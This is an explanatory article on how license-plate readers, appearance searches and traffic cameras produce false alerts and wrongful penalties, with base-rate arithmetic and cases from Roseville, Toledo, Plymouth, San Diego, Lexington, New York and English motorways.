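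Some pairs of characters differ by a single short stroke. If an American plate is 90 pixels wide in the image, each character is about 10 pixels wide and each stroke about 3 pixels thick. A 2 and a 7 both have a stroke at the top and a diagonal running down to the left, and the clearest difference is the foot of the 2. Glare or a plate frame can hide the foot, making the 2 look like a 7. A dark frame along the bottom edge can also look like a foot on a 7. A 9 differs from an 8 mainly by a gap on the lower left, which blur can fill.

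The letter O and the digit 0 are even harder to tell apart because they have almost the same shape on some plates. Software can often distinguish them by position. A standard California car plate has one digit, three letters and three more digits, so a round character among the letters must be an O. Personalised plates don't follow this pattern, and other states have their own. Position also doesn't help distinguish 2 from 7 or 8 from 9, because all four are digits.

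Some of the misreads in Roseville involved characters that don't look much alike. The department's records include a 1 read as a 4, and in April 2025 a supervisor complained to Flock about obvious misreads of this kind. Blurred or badly cropped images are more likely causes of these errors than resemblance.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Small error rates for single characters add up over a whole plate. If a reader gets each character right 99% of the time, and an error in one character doesn't make an error in the next more likely, the chance that it gets all seven right is:

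0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93

So 99% accuracy per character means about 93% accuracy per plate, or roughly one wrong plate in 15.

Flock has at various times claimed accuracy rates from 93% to 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The figures vary partly because they measure different things. The table draws on *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?* by Red Banyan, a public relations firm that advises technology companies, and *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers.

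| Flock's figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 98% | Passing vehicles whose plate the system finds and logs | Whether the reading is correct |
| Over 97% | Readings with the correct issuing state | Whether the characters are correct |
| Over 96% | Single characters read correctly | How many whole plates are correct |
| 93% | Whole plates captured accurately | How many alerts are correct |

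Jalopnik does not specify what the 99% at the top of the range measures. That figure is consistent with the 93% for whole plates if it refers to characters, but not if it also refers to whole plates.

The 96% accuracy for characters looks hard to reconcile with the 93% for plates. If errors are independent, a seven-character plate would be read correctly 0.96⁷, or 75%, of the time. Red Banyan multiplies this by the figures for finding the plate and identifying the state, and calculates that 71% of plates are read correctly. Roseville's 71% is the share of alerts that were wrong, so the match is a coincidence.

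Character errors are probably not independent, though. At 96% accuracy per character, a camera reading a hundred seven-character plates would get 28 characters wrong. If it misreads only seven of the plates, each of those has four wrong characters on average. That could happen if most plates are clear and a few are badly blurred or half hidden, so both of Flock's figures may be true. Outsiders can't check, because Flock has not published its sample sizes or its test conditions beyond describing them as optimal. Red Banyan adds that IPVM, a publication that tests security equipment, says it offered to pay full price for Flock's cameras and was not allowed to buy them.

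### How a good reader can send mostly wrong alerts

Even if 93% of readings are correct, most alerts can be wrong, because wanted cars are rare. Suppose a city's cameras read one million plates, 100 of which belong to vehicles on the hot list. The software reads 95 of these correctly and sends 95 true alerts. Among the other 999,900 readings, about 70,000 are misreads. Nearly all of those match nothing on the list, so they trigger no alert. But if 231 of them happen to match a listed plate, which is about one in every 4,300 readings, the police receive 326 alerts, and 71% of them are wrong.

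These numbers are invented, and quite different ones can give the same result. Red Banyan's example has 1,000 wanted vehicles in a million and one false match in 400 readings, a false-match rate more than ten times higher, and 71% of its alerts are also wrong. The Roseville figure therefore can't show how accurately the city's cameras read plates. For anyone to estimate that, the department would also have to publish how many plates the cameras read and how long its hot list was.

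The length of the hot list matters because a misread triggers an alert only if the wrong string is on the list. If misreads are spread evenly over 30 million possible plates and the list has 100,000 entries, about one misread in 300 will match, which is roughly the rate in the example above. The next table changes only the length of the list and assumes the same 100 wanted vehicles drive past each time.

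| Entries on the hot list | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95 | 23 | 20% |
| 50,000 | 95 | 116 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 95 | 231 | 71% |
| 200,000 | 95 | 462 | 83% |

The share of wrong alerts rises in this table because the added entries are for cars that never come near the cameras, such as those stolen hundreds of miles away. If the added cars were as likely to pass the cameras as those already listed, true alerts would double along with false ones and the share of wrong alerts would stay at 71%, but the police would still have twice as many alerts to check.

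According to the Institute for Justice, some officers have lengthened the list by entering several versions of the same plate, partly to allow for misreads. A version with an 8 in place of a 9 may catch a wanted car whose plate the software misreads, but it may also be the correct plate of someone else's car.

Misreads mostly replace a character with a similar one, and Red Banyan argues that this makes a false match far more likely than chance would suggest. It probably makes one somewhat more likely, since swapping one digit for another usually leaves a valid plate number. It more clearly affects which drivers set off false alerts. Most drivers never will, but a driver whose plate differs from a listed plate by one similar-looking character may do so repeatedly, like the Roseville resident with the 9.

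Real counts from the same area are of a similar order to those in the example. The *Transparency Portal* of the sheriff's office in Placer County, which includes Roseville, lists 913,642 vehicles detected by the office's 36 Flock cameras in the 30 days up to 19 September 2024. The cameras produced 1,013 hot-list hits, about one for every 900 vehicles. The office does not separate correct hits from wrong ones. If 71% were misreads, as in Roseville, about one vehicle in 1,270 would be falsely matched, which is over three times the rate in the example but still under 0.1%.

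### Flock's explanation and the city's reply

Flock doesn't deny the misreads but considers Roseville atypical. A spokeswoman called it a "particularly unique deployment" that the city had asked for. The city has its cameras capture only the backs of vehicles to avoid photographing drivers' faces. Flock says the setup also included older hardware, and the cameras stood higher and further from traffic than the company usually recommends.

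Distance and height are plausible causes, since both leave fewer pixels for each character. Photographing only rear plates is a weaker explanation, since they carry the same characters as front plates, but it could matter if it forced the cameras into worse positions. Jalopnik objects that Flock itself installs and maintains its equipment, and asks why the company did not replace the older cameras.

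By the arithmetic above, if new camera positions halved the misreads, false alerts would fall from 231 to about 116, and 55% of alerts would still be wrong. If the reader got 99% of whole plates right instead of 93%, that share would drop to about a quarter. Flock's explanation could therefore account for much of the problem, but a modest improvement would leave most alerts wrong.

Flock apologised for errors the department reported, and proposed moving cameras and updating the software to deal with blurred and overexposed plates. A Flock product manager told the police in an email quoted by Carscoops that he was "writing code as we speak". The company now says the cameras' performance in Roseville has improved significantly since 2024. The city has not confirmed this, saying its accuracy data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete and it has not done enough analysis to determine how much has changed.

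However, in April 2025 a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong. A single week is a small sample, and the supervisor may have written because it was unusually bad. If 71% of alerts were still misreads, a week with 17 alerts would have at least 16 misreads about one time in 40. The complaint is hard to reconcile with a large improvement by that spring, but it is not evidence about the cameras in 2026. The department could settle the matter by repeating its count for a recent year, if dispatchers record what they find when they check each alert.

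The 71% also leaves out vehicles that the cameras missed. Roseville police documented that the system failed to report several cars they were looking for, in cases including mailbox burglaries, a deli break-in and reckless driving. A misread can cause a miss as well as a false alert, because if the system reads a 9 on a wanted car's plate as an 8, the plate no longer matches its entry. According to Carscoops, Flock was working on tools to detect missed vehicles automatically.

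The department has spent about $450,000 on the cameras since 2020 and still uses them. It says they have helped solve crimes that might otherwise have gone unsolved. Its staff meet with Flock twice a month to discuss the problems.

### How Roseville checks an alert

The department requires these steps before officers act on an alert:

1. A dispatcher compares the plate in the photograph with the plate on the hot list.
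2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it is still wanted.
3. If the plates appear to match, officers search the area where the camera last saw the vehicle.
4. An officer looks at the actual plate and compares it with the one on the hot list.
5. The officer reads the number aloud to the dispatcher.
6. Officers stop the vehicle only after the department confirms that there is still an active criminal violation associated with it.

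The dispatcher probably catches most misreads by looking at the photograph. Someone who sees a 9 in the picture and an 8 on the list can reject the alert without special skill. This is easier than judging the image from Kenwood High School, which Omnilert says still looks like a gun to most people. Roseville's staff also see a correct match in nearly three alerts out of ten, so they are less likely to dismiss a correct alert out of habit than reviewers who almost never see a gun.

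If the photograph is blurred, however, the dispatcher has no more detail than the software had, and may see the 8 that the software suggested. The officer's check of the actual plate doesn't depend on the photograph. Reading the number aloud brings in a second person, in case the officer sees what he expects to see.

Calling the other agency catches outdated entries but not misreads. When the software has misread a plate, the agency will correctly confirm that the listed plate is still wanted. That could make the dispatcher more confident in the alert, even though the car in the photograph has a different plate.

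The published steps don't mention comparing the vehicle's make and colour with the description of the wanted one, although Flock's software records both. A mismatch would be a quick warning of a misread but not proof of one, since thieves sometimes put a stolen plate on a different car. In that case, the mismatch is a reason to investigate.

The workload seems manageable, since the 1,427 alerts come to about two a day. The Placer County sheriff's cameras produced about 34 hits a day, though the two agencies may not count the same things. The sheriff's policy also requires a person to verify every hit, and with that many, there is much less time for each.

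The claim that no misread led to a stop rests on the department's own records. The department gives the number as zero on its website, but Davis Vanguard reports its more cautious statement that it was not aware of any wrongful stops or arrests. A driver who was stopped briefly and let go might never learn that a camera was the reason. But an arrest or a stop at gunpoint would be hard to overlook, and nobody has reported one there.

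California law does not require police to verify an alert before they stop a car. Jalopnik, citing the Policing Project at New York University's law school, names six states that do: Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington.

### The stop in Toledo

On 11 April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, set off a stolen-vehicle alert for a red Dodge Ram pickup. The software reported a plate that belonged to a Chevrolet Malibu. Twelve days later, the Toledo Police Department acknowledged in a briefing, *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024* (2024), that the camera had misread the plate and that neither the truck nor its plate was stolen.

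The Institute for Justice says the plate reader misread a 7 as a 2. Atlanta Black Star's *‘Get the… Off Me!’* (2025) gives the truck's plate as JLL 7637 and the stolen one as JLL 7362. The last digits fit the institute's description, but the 6 and the 3 are also swapped. Plate readers rarely swap neighbouring characters, while people often do when copying a number, so one of the plate numbers in the article is probably wrong.

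Adrian Wilson, an officer with a police dog, found the truck and stopped its driver, Brandon Upchurch. Upchurch later sued, alleging that Wilson pointed a gun at him and ordered him to throw his keys out of the window without explaining why. When Wilson radioed for backup, he read out the truck's actual plate number. Upchurch alleges that Wilson therefore knew it did not match the alert, and that the dispatcher also told Wilson the truck was not stolen. Wilson continued because he believed, from Upchurch's behaviour, "that there was something more to the situation".

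More officers arrived and aimed their guns at the truck. Wilson then released the dog, which bit Upchurch and pulled him to the ground. The police say Upchurch had walked away and refused an order to lie down. According to Atlanta Black Star, he was about to kneel on the grass at the roadside. He received hospital treatment and then spent several hours in jail.

Toledo also had a rule that could have prevented the stop. The complaint says the department's regulations require officers to check visually that the plate of an allegedly stolen car matches the alert. WTOL's *Toledo police say investigation into K-9 use during traffic stop* reports that an internal investigation found Wilson had not done this, and that he received a reprimand. The investigation also found that his use of the dog complied with department policy. The police chief, Michael Troendle, nevertheless said "a different course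 of action might have produced a more favorable outcome".

The timing of the check mattered. In Roseville, a dispatcher looks at the photograph before officers search for the car, and an officer reads the actual plate number to dispatch before any stop. If Upchurch's complaint is accurate, Wilson read the correct number to dispatch only after drawing his gun. By then he was judging the driver's reaction as well as the plate, and a man who doesn't understand why an officer is pointing a gun at him may well seem suspicious.

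The police charged Upchurch with resisting arrest and obstructing official business, and three months later Wilson added a third charge, for disobeying a lawful order. All the charges were dismissed in August 2024, Atlanta Black Star reports. Upchurch sued Wilson and the city in federal court in April 2025, seeking at least $75,000. He later agreed to a settlement that needed the city council's approval, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’*. da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* puts the settlement at $35,000.

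## Plates read correctly but matched to the wrong record

A plate reader can read every character correctly and still flag the wrong car if the hot list contains a bad entry. In the summer of 2026, one incomplete entry led police in Minnesota and Nebraska to stop two motoring journalists who were test-driving Range Rovers. Neither car was stolen or carried the plate the police were looking for.

### Two stops from one incomplete entry

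Jaguar Land Rover lends journalists cars registered in New Jersey, where manufacturer plates have two large digits, two much smaller ones and three large letters. Someone lost the plate 34 03 DTM during a photo shoot in Los Angeles, and the company reported the loss. On 24 June 2026 an officer entered it as "34DTM" in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database that supplies hot lists to plate readers across the country. Feder traces the entry to a Los Angeles County sheriff's station in *I Reported on Flock’s Cameras. Now I’m One of the System’s Mistakes*. He adds that police file a lost plate as stolen because anyone who finds it could put it on another car.

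Joel Feder, who works for the motoring site The Drive, was testing a gold Range Rover in Plymouth, Minnesota, when a Flock camera flagged its plate, 34 10 DTM, on 26 June. The police couldn't find the car, which was in Feder's garage. A camera flagged it again two days later. Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) says that Officer Max Ganshyn looked up "34DTM" in NCIC, learned that it was a lost manufacturer's plate, and found the car parked outside a department store. He and other officers waited for the driver, then boxed the car in with their vehicles.

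In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, Feder (2026) describes officers shouting at him to get out and patting him down. They kept their hands on their guns but did not draw them. One officer later showed him the two photographs from the alert, and the 10 was legible in the close-up of the plate. A call to Jaguar Land Rover eventually explained the mix-up. Ganshyn told Feder that cameras had been tracking four other cars with 34 ## DTM plates around Minnesota that week. Ganshyn also advised him to leave the Range Rover at home, since a neighbouring police force could receive the same alert.

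In mid-July the same entry led police to stop Tim Esterdahl in Scotts Bluff, Nebraska. His plate was 34 08 DTM, according to Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*. Esterdahl (2026) says in *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* that he had paperwork for the car, but the officer couldn't find its vehicle identification number in the police database. Manufacturers' press cars are often missing from it because they have not yet been sold or titled. A replacement plate had reached the regional fleet office the day before, but nobody had fitted it.

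### Exact and partial matching

Feder first assumed the software had overlooked the small digits, but Flock's chief communications officer, Joshua Thomas, told him a full-size 10 would have produced the same alert. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his explanation that the software only checked whether the listed characters were there: "It just didn't say if there's more here, then don't do it."

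Thomas described the rule only in words. The simplest version that fits his description looks for the listed characters in order and ignores any others between them. A search for the unbroken string 34DTM would not have matched Feder's plate, because the 10 interrupts it. In pseudocode, the partial test and an exact test look like this:

```
LISTED CHARACTERS PRESENT
start at the first character of the plate
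for each character in the listed entry:
    look for it from the current position onwards
    if it is missing: no match, stop
    move to the position just after it
after the last listed character: match

WHOLE PLATE EQUAL
if the plate and the listed entry are identical: match
otherwise: no match
```

The table applies both tests to the faulty entry, and the exact test to the entry that the officer should have made.

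| Plate on the car | Characters present, entry 34DTM | Whole plate equal, entry 34DTM | Whole plate equal, entry 3403DTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 03 DTM (the lost plate) | Match | No match | Match |
| 34 10 DTM (Feder) | Match | No match | No match |
| 34 08 DTM (Esterdahl) | Match | No match | No match |
| 35 10 DTM | No match | No match | No match |

The partial test accepts all 100 plates from 34 00 DTM to 34 99 DTM, 99 of which nobody had reported lost. An exact test would have spared both journalists, but with the faulty entry it would also have missed the lost plate. An exact test is safe only when both the entry and the reading are complete. If the software had dropped the small digits, both tests would have matched Feder's car to "34DTM".

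Partial matching exists because witnesses often remember only part of a plate. Thomas says police want an alert even if that part is all they have. But short fragments produce many alerts. If a witness remembers only the letters DTM, and the three letters on ordinary plates are evenly distributed, one plate in 17,576 will match, so a network that reads a million such plates a day would flag about 57. Detectives who enter a fragment on purpose expect this and can narrow the results by place, time and type of car. The officers in Plymouth, by contrast, received what looked like a complete plate number.

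Software can keep partial matches and still show officers which ones are partial. It could run the exact test first and, if only the partial test succeeds, label the alert "partial match" and highlight the extra characters. Feder suggested this to Thomas, who called it "fair feedback" and said Flock was discussing with the FBI how to give officers more context. Feder also thinks the database should reject incomplete numbers. That would need a separate rule for each type of plate, because a complete number on a personalised plate can be five characters long.

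### Searching by appearance

Police can also search for a vehicle without a plate number. The cameras photograph every passing vehicle and record its make, colour and distinctive features as well as its plate, according to Security Management. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* describes a Flock tool called Freeform, which searches for images that match a description an officer types in ordinary words. The search can correctly return a car of the right model and colour that is not the one police are looking for.

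On 26 November 2025, San Diego police were looking for an attempted carjacker in a red Alfa Romeo with tinted windows. According to Times of San Diego, officers tried to stop the car in the Golden Hill area, but it fled at up to 100 miles an hour and they never got a clear look at the plate. A Flock camera photographed a red Alfa Romeo in Old Town, five miles away, 23 seconds after the attempted stop. A car would have had to average about 780 miles an hour to cover that distance in time, so unless one of the recorded times was badly wrong, these were two different cars.

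A detective who had taken part in the chase nevertheless wrote that he "recognized the vehicle" by its red paint and black tinted windows. Officers found the Alfa Romeo in Old Town and arrested the three men who had been in it. The victim had described a man in a grey hooded sweatshirt, while the passenger, Hugo Parra, wore a white one. But when police brought the victim to see the men, he said he recognised Parra by his jacket, beard and skin colour. Police searched the car and found no weapons. The driver, Ariel Beltran, got out on bail the day after the arrest, but Parra spent nearly a month in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

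The two men say their route to Old Town passed several other Flock cameras, so a search for Beltran's actual plate might have supported their account. They have each claimed $1.5 million from the city. The city has denied the claims, and their lawyer plans to sue. The police declined to comment.

In Lexington, Kentucky, a driver reported an armed road-rage attack at about 3 am on a Saturday in September 2026. LEX 18's *Lexington couple questions Flock cameras after lead mismatches their car* reports that the victim described a dark Ram 2500, a large pickup truck, but had no plate number. Officers entered the description in Flock and found a truck belonging to Will Penn. They showed the image to the victim, who was "very confident" it was the right truck. At 3:56 am, police cars began arriving at the house where Penn lives with his 94-year-old grandmother.

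WKMS's *Flock search that led Lexington police to surround wrong home intensifies debate* (2026) says doorbell footage shows one officer with his gun out before he knocked. The officers soon told Penn and his fiancée that they were not suspects, and left about ten minutes later. The department has not explained how it ruled out the truck, and still had not found the attacker when WKMS published its report.

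### How many vehicles fit a description

The next table estimates how many of a city's one million vehicles would fit each description. The proportions are rough assumptions, not registration figures.

| | Red Alfa Romeo, tinted windows | Dark Ram 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Right make or model | 500 (1 in 2,000) | 5,000 (1 in 200) |
| Right colour | 100 (1 in 5) | 2,000 (2 in 5) |
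| Tinted windows | 50 (1 in 2) | Not in the description |

Even for an unusual make of car, the description would fit 49 innocent vehicles if the offender's car was also registered in the city. For the pickup, it would fit about 2,000. Time and place can narrow these numbers considerably, and Lexington police relied on this. WKMS quotes a police statement that "due to the time of day" the search had returned only one matching vehicle.

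But a single result means only that one matching truck passed a camera. Others may have been on the road, because Lexington has 125 Flock cameras and most journeys can avoid a given camera. If 1% of the 2,000 pickups are out between 3 and 4 am, there are 20 trucks on the road besides the offender's. If all 21 are equally likely to pass a camera and exactly one does, the chance that it is the offender's is 1 in 21, or about 5%, however many cameras the city has.

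In a city a quarter of the size, with five innocent trucks out at that hour, the chance rises to 1 in 6. A camera on the offender's likely route would raise it further, and witnesses in Lexington had reported which way the truck was heading. Such a result is a reasonable place to start but weak evidence against the owner.

Unusual features can make a search much more precise. Penn chases storms, and his truck has a weather station, an antenna, a light bar and backward-facing lights. He says no other truck in the city looks remotely like it. If the victim mentioned this equipment, the match was far stronger than the estimate suggests. If not, the equipment in the photograph was a reason to doubt the match. The police have not published the full description, but an officer at the house told Penn that the wanted vehicle was "eerily identical" to his.

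The victim's confidence is weaker evidence than it seems. The software chose the image because it fitted the victim's description, so the victim was bound to find it familiar. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Lead Police To Identify Wrong Car In Road Rage Case* similarly argues that the police invited confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, by showing the victim their first match. Officers could have shown the victim a photograph of Penn's truck among photographs of several other dark Ram 2500s. If the victim had picked out Penn's truck, the police would have gained some new information.

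### Who is responsible for a false match

Whoever typed the entry made the first mistake in the Range Rover stops, but others had chances to catch it before a driver was stopped. Everyone involved has a partial defence. Flock's software found the characters on its list. The Plymouth police chief, Eric Fadden, told Feder that his officers had missed the 10 but had acted by the book, and that Flock had done its job. Thomas told The Drive that "a human didn't put enough information into the system". By these accounts, most of the fault lies with the person who typed the entry.

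Flock's software had both the listed characters and a photograph of the whole plate, and Thomas accepts that the extra digits were visible. The company chose to ignore those digits when matching plates and not to point them out in the alert. Flock says police prefer this, which explains why it sends the alert but not why the alert should look the same as one for an exact match.

In a statement to FOX 9, the police argued that Flock made no difference to the result because an officer who checked the plate by hand would have received the same information from NCIC (*Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*). That is likely if the officer also left out the small digits, which Fadden says he might have done himself. But an officer on patrol checks a few plates at a time, while the cameras picked up at least five cars with similar plates in one state within a week.

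Correcting the entry was also difficult because only the agency that made it can change it, so Plymouth's officers asked Jaguar Land Rover to contact Los Angeles. In *Flock’s CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Feder that a police force can suppress a bad entry in its own system, but this doesn't affect alerts elsewhere. He would like police forces to be able to challenge each other's entries, and the database to delete a challenged entry unless the force that made it defends it within a day or a week.

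Langley also wants entries to expire unless investigators renew them. A seven-day limit could have prevented Esterdahl's stop in Nebraska, which came about three weeks after the faulty entry, but not Feder's in Plymouth, which came four days after. A 30-day limit would have prevented neither. Flock could introduce the "partial match" label without waiting for the FBI, and the label might have helped in both cases.

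### Whether officers treat an alert as a lead

Flock says that an alert is not probable cause, the level of evidence that American police need for an arrest. A brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard, so an alert might still justify a stop. The company went further in a statement to FOX 9, saying that police should not stop a car because of an alert alone and that officers should first check the plate and the vehicle themselves.

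In Plymouth, Ganshyn checked the alert by searching NCIC for the same five characters it had given him. The search returned the record that had caused the alert, so it could confirm only that the record existed. To test the match, he needed to compare the record with the plate on the car, and he had the chance because the car was parked and empty when he arrived. Fadden defends the show of force by saying that a stolen plate is a felony and that the driver might have been armed or tried to escape. Those concerns may explain how the officers made the stop, but they also made it more important to check the plate first.

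By the time San Diego officers took Parra to jail, they had more than the camera image, including the victim's identification. They also had the two recorded times, which should have ruled the car out. Lexington police said the image was a lead and only one component of the investigation, and that following it up was not a misidentification. They dropped the lead within minutes of speaking to Penn, but they had already surrounded his house.

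The Institute for Justice found at least 27 cases of errors involving fixed plate readers since 2018 in press reports and court records. Machine errors accounted for about a third, and the rest involved people entering wrong information or misinterpreting the results. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the mistake. Stops at gunpoint are more likely to reach the news or a court, so the proportion among all such errors is probably lower.

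Oak Park, Illinois, regularly published figures that don't depend on press coverage. In a typical reporting period, at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert ended with the police releasing the driver because of data problems. Either officers there were not checking alerts properly before stopping cars, or their checks could not detect the bad data.

Langley accepts that officers will make mistakes despite their training. He says the software therefore withholds an alert if its confidence in even one character is low, for instance 80% for the last character and 99% for the others. This guards against misreads, but it could not have helped Feder, because the software had read the listed characters correctly.

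Flock's accuracy claims may also discourage officers from checking. Langley says officers question fewer than one alert in a million. Security Management cites a figure of nine inaccurate alerts per million from Flock's website but could not verify it. Roseville police counted 1,011 misreads in 1,427 alerts. At the rate on Flock's website, that many misreads would be expected from about 112 million alerts. Flock may have improved its software since then, but its figure includes only reported errors, so a wrong alert that an officer dismisses without telling the company counts as a success.

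Plymouth's city council voted in September 2026 to end its contract with Flock, with only the mayor voting against, according to CBS News' *Plymouth City Council votes to terminate contract with Flock*. The main reason was concern about data privacy rather than the mistaken stop, according to *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras* (Kelley, 2026).

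## Traffic penalties caused by wrong settings and timing

A driver can receive a penalty for something that was not an offence even when a traffic camera records the right vehicle and reads its plate correctly. This can happen when the system uses the wrong end point for a bus lane, or a speed limit that was not on the sign when the car passed. In New York, wrong settings in bus-mounted cameras led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets in 2024. In England, a timing fault between motorway signs and speed cameras caused about 2,650 wrongful camera activations from 2021 to 2025.

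### How a bus camera infers an offence

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's buses, puts cameras on their windscreens to catch vehicles that block bus lanes. The supplier, Hayden AI, has an $83 million contract for more than a thousand camera systems, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. In June 2024 the MTA extended the programme to double parking and blocked bus stops (MTA, 2024).

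A system of this kind has to combine several pieces of information before it can report an offence:

1. A detector finds the vehicle in the footage, and a plate reader reads its plate.
2. Satellite positioning locates the bus, and the software works out from the image where the vehicle is in relation to it.
3. The software looks up that position on a map of kerb rules, which records where the bus lane runs and when it is in force.
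4. Timed frames or a second sighting show whether the vehicle is standing in the lane or only passing through.
5. A calendar for each route determines whether the driver gets a warning or a fine.

The cameras then send the plate, location and time to the New York City Department of Transportation, which reviews the case, according to Mass Transit's *MTA activates Automated Camera Enforcement on 14 bus routes across New York*.

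An error at any step can produce a mistaken ticket. The MTA traced the mistaken tickets to the map and the calendar, not to satellite positioning. Positioning errors can also be large enough to matter. Among tall buildings, satellite positions are often wrong by 10 metres or more, about two car lengths, which can make a legally parked car appear to be in a bus lane.

### Two wrong settings on two routes

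The M79 bus lane on East 79th Street has gaps where drivers may park under the city's alternate-side rules, which require them to move their cars at set times for street cleaning. The system's settings did not account for these gaps, so more than 870 legally parked vehicles received tickets.

The system also issued fines too early. State law requires 60 days of warnings when camera enforcement begins, and both the M79 and another route, the Bx35, were still in that period. Together, the two errors account for the 3,800 tickets.

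If all the tickets fell within the warning period, as the MTA's account implies, a correct calendar would have prevented every fine. The owners of the 870 legally parked vehicles would have received undeserved warnings instead, and their complaints could have exposed the faulty map at no cost to them. The MTA's communications director, Tim Minton, told NBC New York that the warning phase exists partly "to work out any issues before anyone is actually ticketed".

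The calendar needed more than one start date per route. According to Mass Transit, routes that already had bus-lane cameras got a warning period only for double parking and bus-stop violations, while fines for blocking the lane continued. If someone had entered a new route as an existing one, the system would have issued bus-lane fines from the first day. This could have been the cause, but Minton described the fault only as a kink in "the timing of warnings".

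Charley Territo of Hayden AI said the problems "had nothing to do with the AI or the technology" and called them a configuration issue, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers who block bus lanes* (2025). He is right about the detector, which found real cars and plates, so retraining it would not have fixed the problems. But the MTA bought a system to report offences, which needs a correct map and calendar to work.

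Every fine issued on the two affected routes during the warning period was wrong, but figures for the whole programme would have hidden this. NBC New York (2024) later reported that bus cameras had caught more than 293,000 vehicles so far that year. The 3,800 mistaken tickets equal about 1.3% of that number, which would suggest an accuracy of nearly 99%.

### Why reviewers approved the tickets

The city says a person reviews every violation its automated cameras report. It would not tell NBC New York how many people do this work or how they missed hundreds of faulty tickets. The cameras, including those for speeding and red lights, generate more than 40,000 violations a day. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, a day's cases would take about 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Reviewers in a hurry are also prone to the automation bias described in the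 Kenwood case.

About 2,900 of the 3,800 tickets did not involve legal parking spots, and their footage presumably showed what the ticket described, a vehicle blocking a bus lane. More time to review them would not have helped, because a reviewer could find the error only by knowing when fines could begin on that route.

Johnatan Cuji was one of the drivers ticketed while legally parked. His ticket included a photograph in which, he says, his car is plainly "before the line" where the bus lane starts. A reviewer who compared the car with the road markings could have rejected the ticket. Either nobody made the comparison or the reviewer trusted the system's location over the markings.

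Drivers noticed the pattern because they knew the street. George Han received three tickets in one day and about ten in all for parking in spots he knew were legal. The MTA has since cancelled all 3,800 tickets, promised refunds and corrected the settings.

The MTA (2024) announced in September that fines start at $50 and rise to $250 for repeat violators. Ten tickets could cost a driver between $500 and $2,500. The rising scale is meant to deter repeat violations, but it also charges the most to someone who parks legally in the same wrongly mapped spot every day.

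### How a lawful speed became an offence in England

Many English motorways have electronic signs that display a variable speed limit, which falls when traffic is heavy. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs motorways and major A roads, sets these limits and supplies the cameras, while the police decide whom to prosecute. The cameras in this case are the HADECS3X type, which National Highways began installing in a 2019 upgrade.

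According to Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra*, a traffic management system called MIDAS changes the limit on the signs, and the HADECS3X camera took about 17.33 seconds to adopt the new limit. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* calls this a "programmed delay", which suggests that someone chose it. Some delay makes sense when a limit falls, because drivers close to the sign need time to slow down. But when a limit rises, the same delay means the camera keeps applying the old, lower limit after the sign has changed.

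The first row of the table follows an example in Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), in which a limit rises from 40 to 50 mph. The times and the other rows are invented. In every row the driver passes the camera at 49 mph.

| What the sign does | When the driver passes | Limit on the sign | Limit in the camera | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 40 to 50 | 10 seconds later | 50 | 40 | Lawful driver recorded as speeding |
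| Falls from 50 to 40 | 10 seconds later | 40 | 50 | Driver over the limit not recorded |
| Rises from 40 to 50, then returns to 40 after 12 seconds | 8 seconds after the rise | 50 | 40 | Lawful driver recorded as speeding |
| Rises from 40 to 50, then returns to 40 after 12 seconds | 14 seconds after the rise | 40 | 40 | Driver recorded after only 2 seconds to slow down |

A car at 49 mph travels about 380 metres in 17.33 seconds. A driver who sees the sign change from a few hundred metres away can easily speed up and reach the camera before it updates to the new limit.

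A delay after every increase in the speed limit probably can't explain the whole fault. The 2,650 wrongful activations came from 154 cameras, or about 17 per camera in nearly five years. Variable limits on a busy motorway change often, and many cars pass in each 17-second window, so such a delay should have caused far more errors. Presumably the system handled most ordinary increases differently.

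An independent review led by Tracey Westall supports a narrower explanation, that the camera system failed to recognise rapid changes of limit in specific circumstances, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras...* (2026). Motori Magazine likewise describes a limit that changes and then quickly changes back. The last two rows of the table show this case, with the camera staying at 40 throughout.

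That explanation also fits the two kinds of error that Lightwood, a transport minister, described to Parliament in December 2025. *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* says that some drivers were detected as speeding after the limit had changed, and that others did not have enough time to respond to a change. If the camera never registered the brief rise to 50, it would allow no extra time after the return to 40.

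Published accounts differ on the length of the delay. The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped* gave it as around ten seconds in January 2026, while the figure of 17.33 seconds appeared that November. Either delay is consistent with the explanation, but a test for the fault would need the correct figure.

### From one dashcam to 154 cameras

A driver's dashcam footage revealed the fault by showing a mismatch between the traffic management system and the camera. On 25 January 2025, Avon and Somerset Constabulary told National Highways about a possible problem with an offence on the M5. Westall writes that the fault could have gone undetected without the footage.

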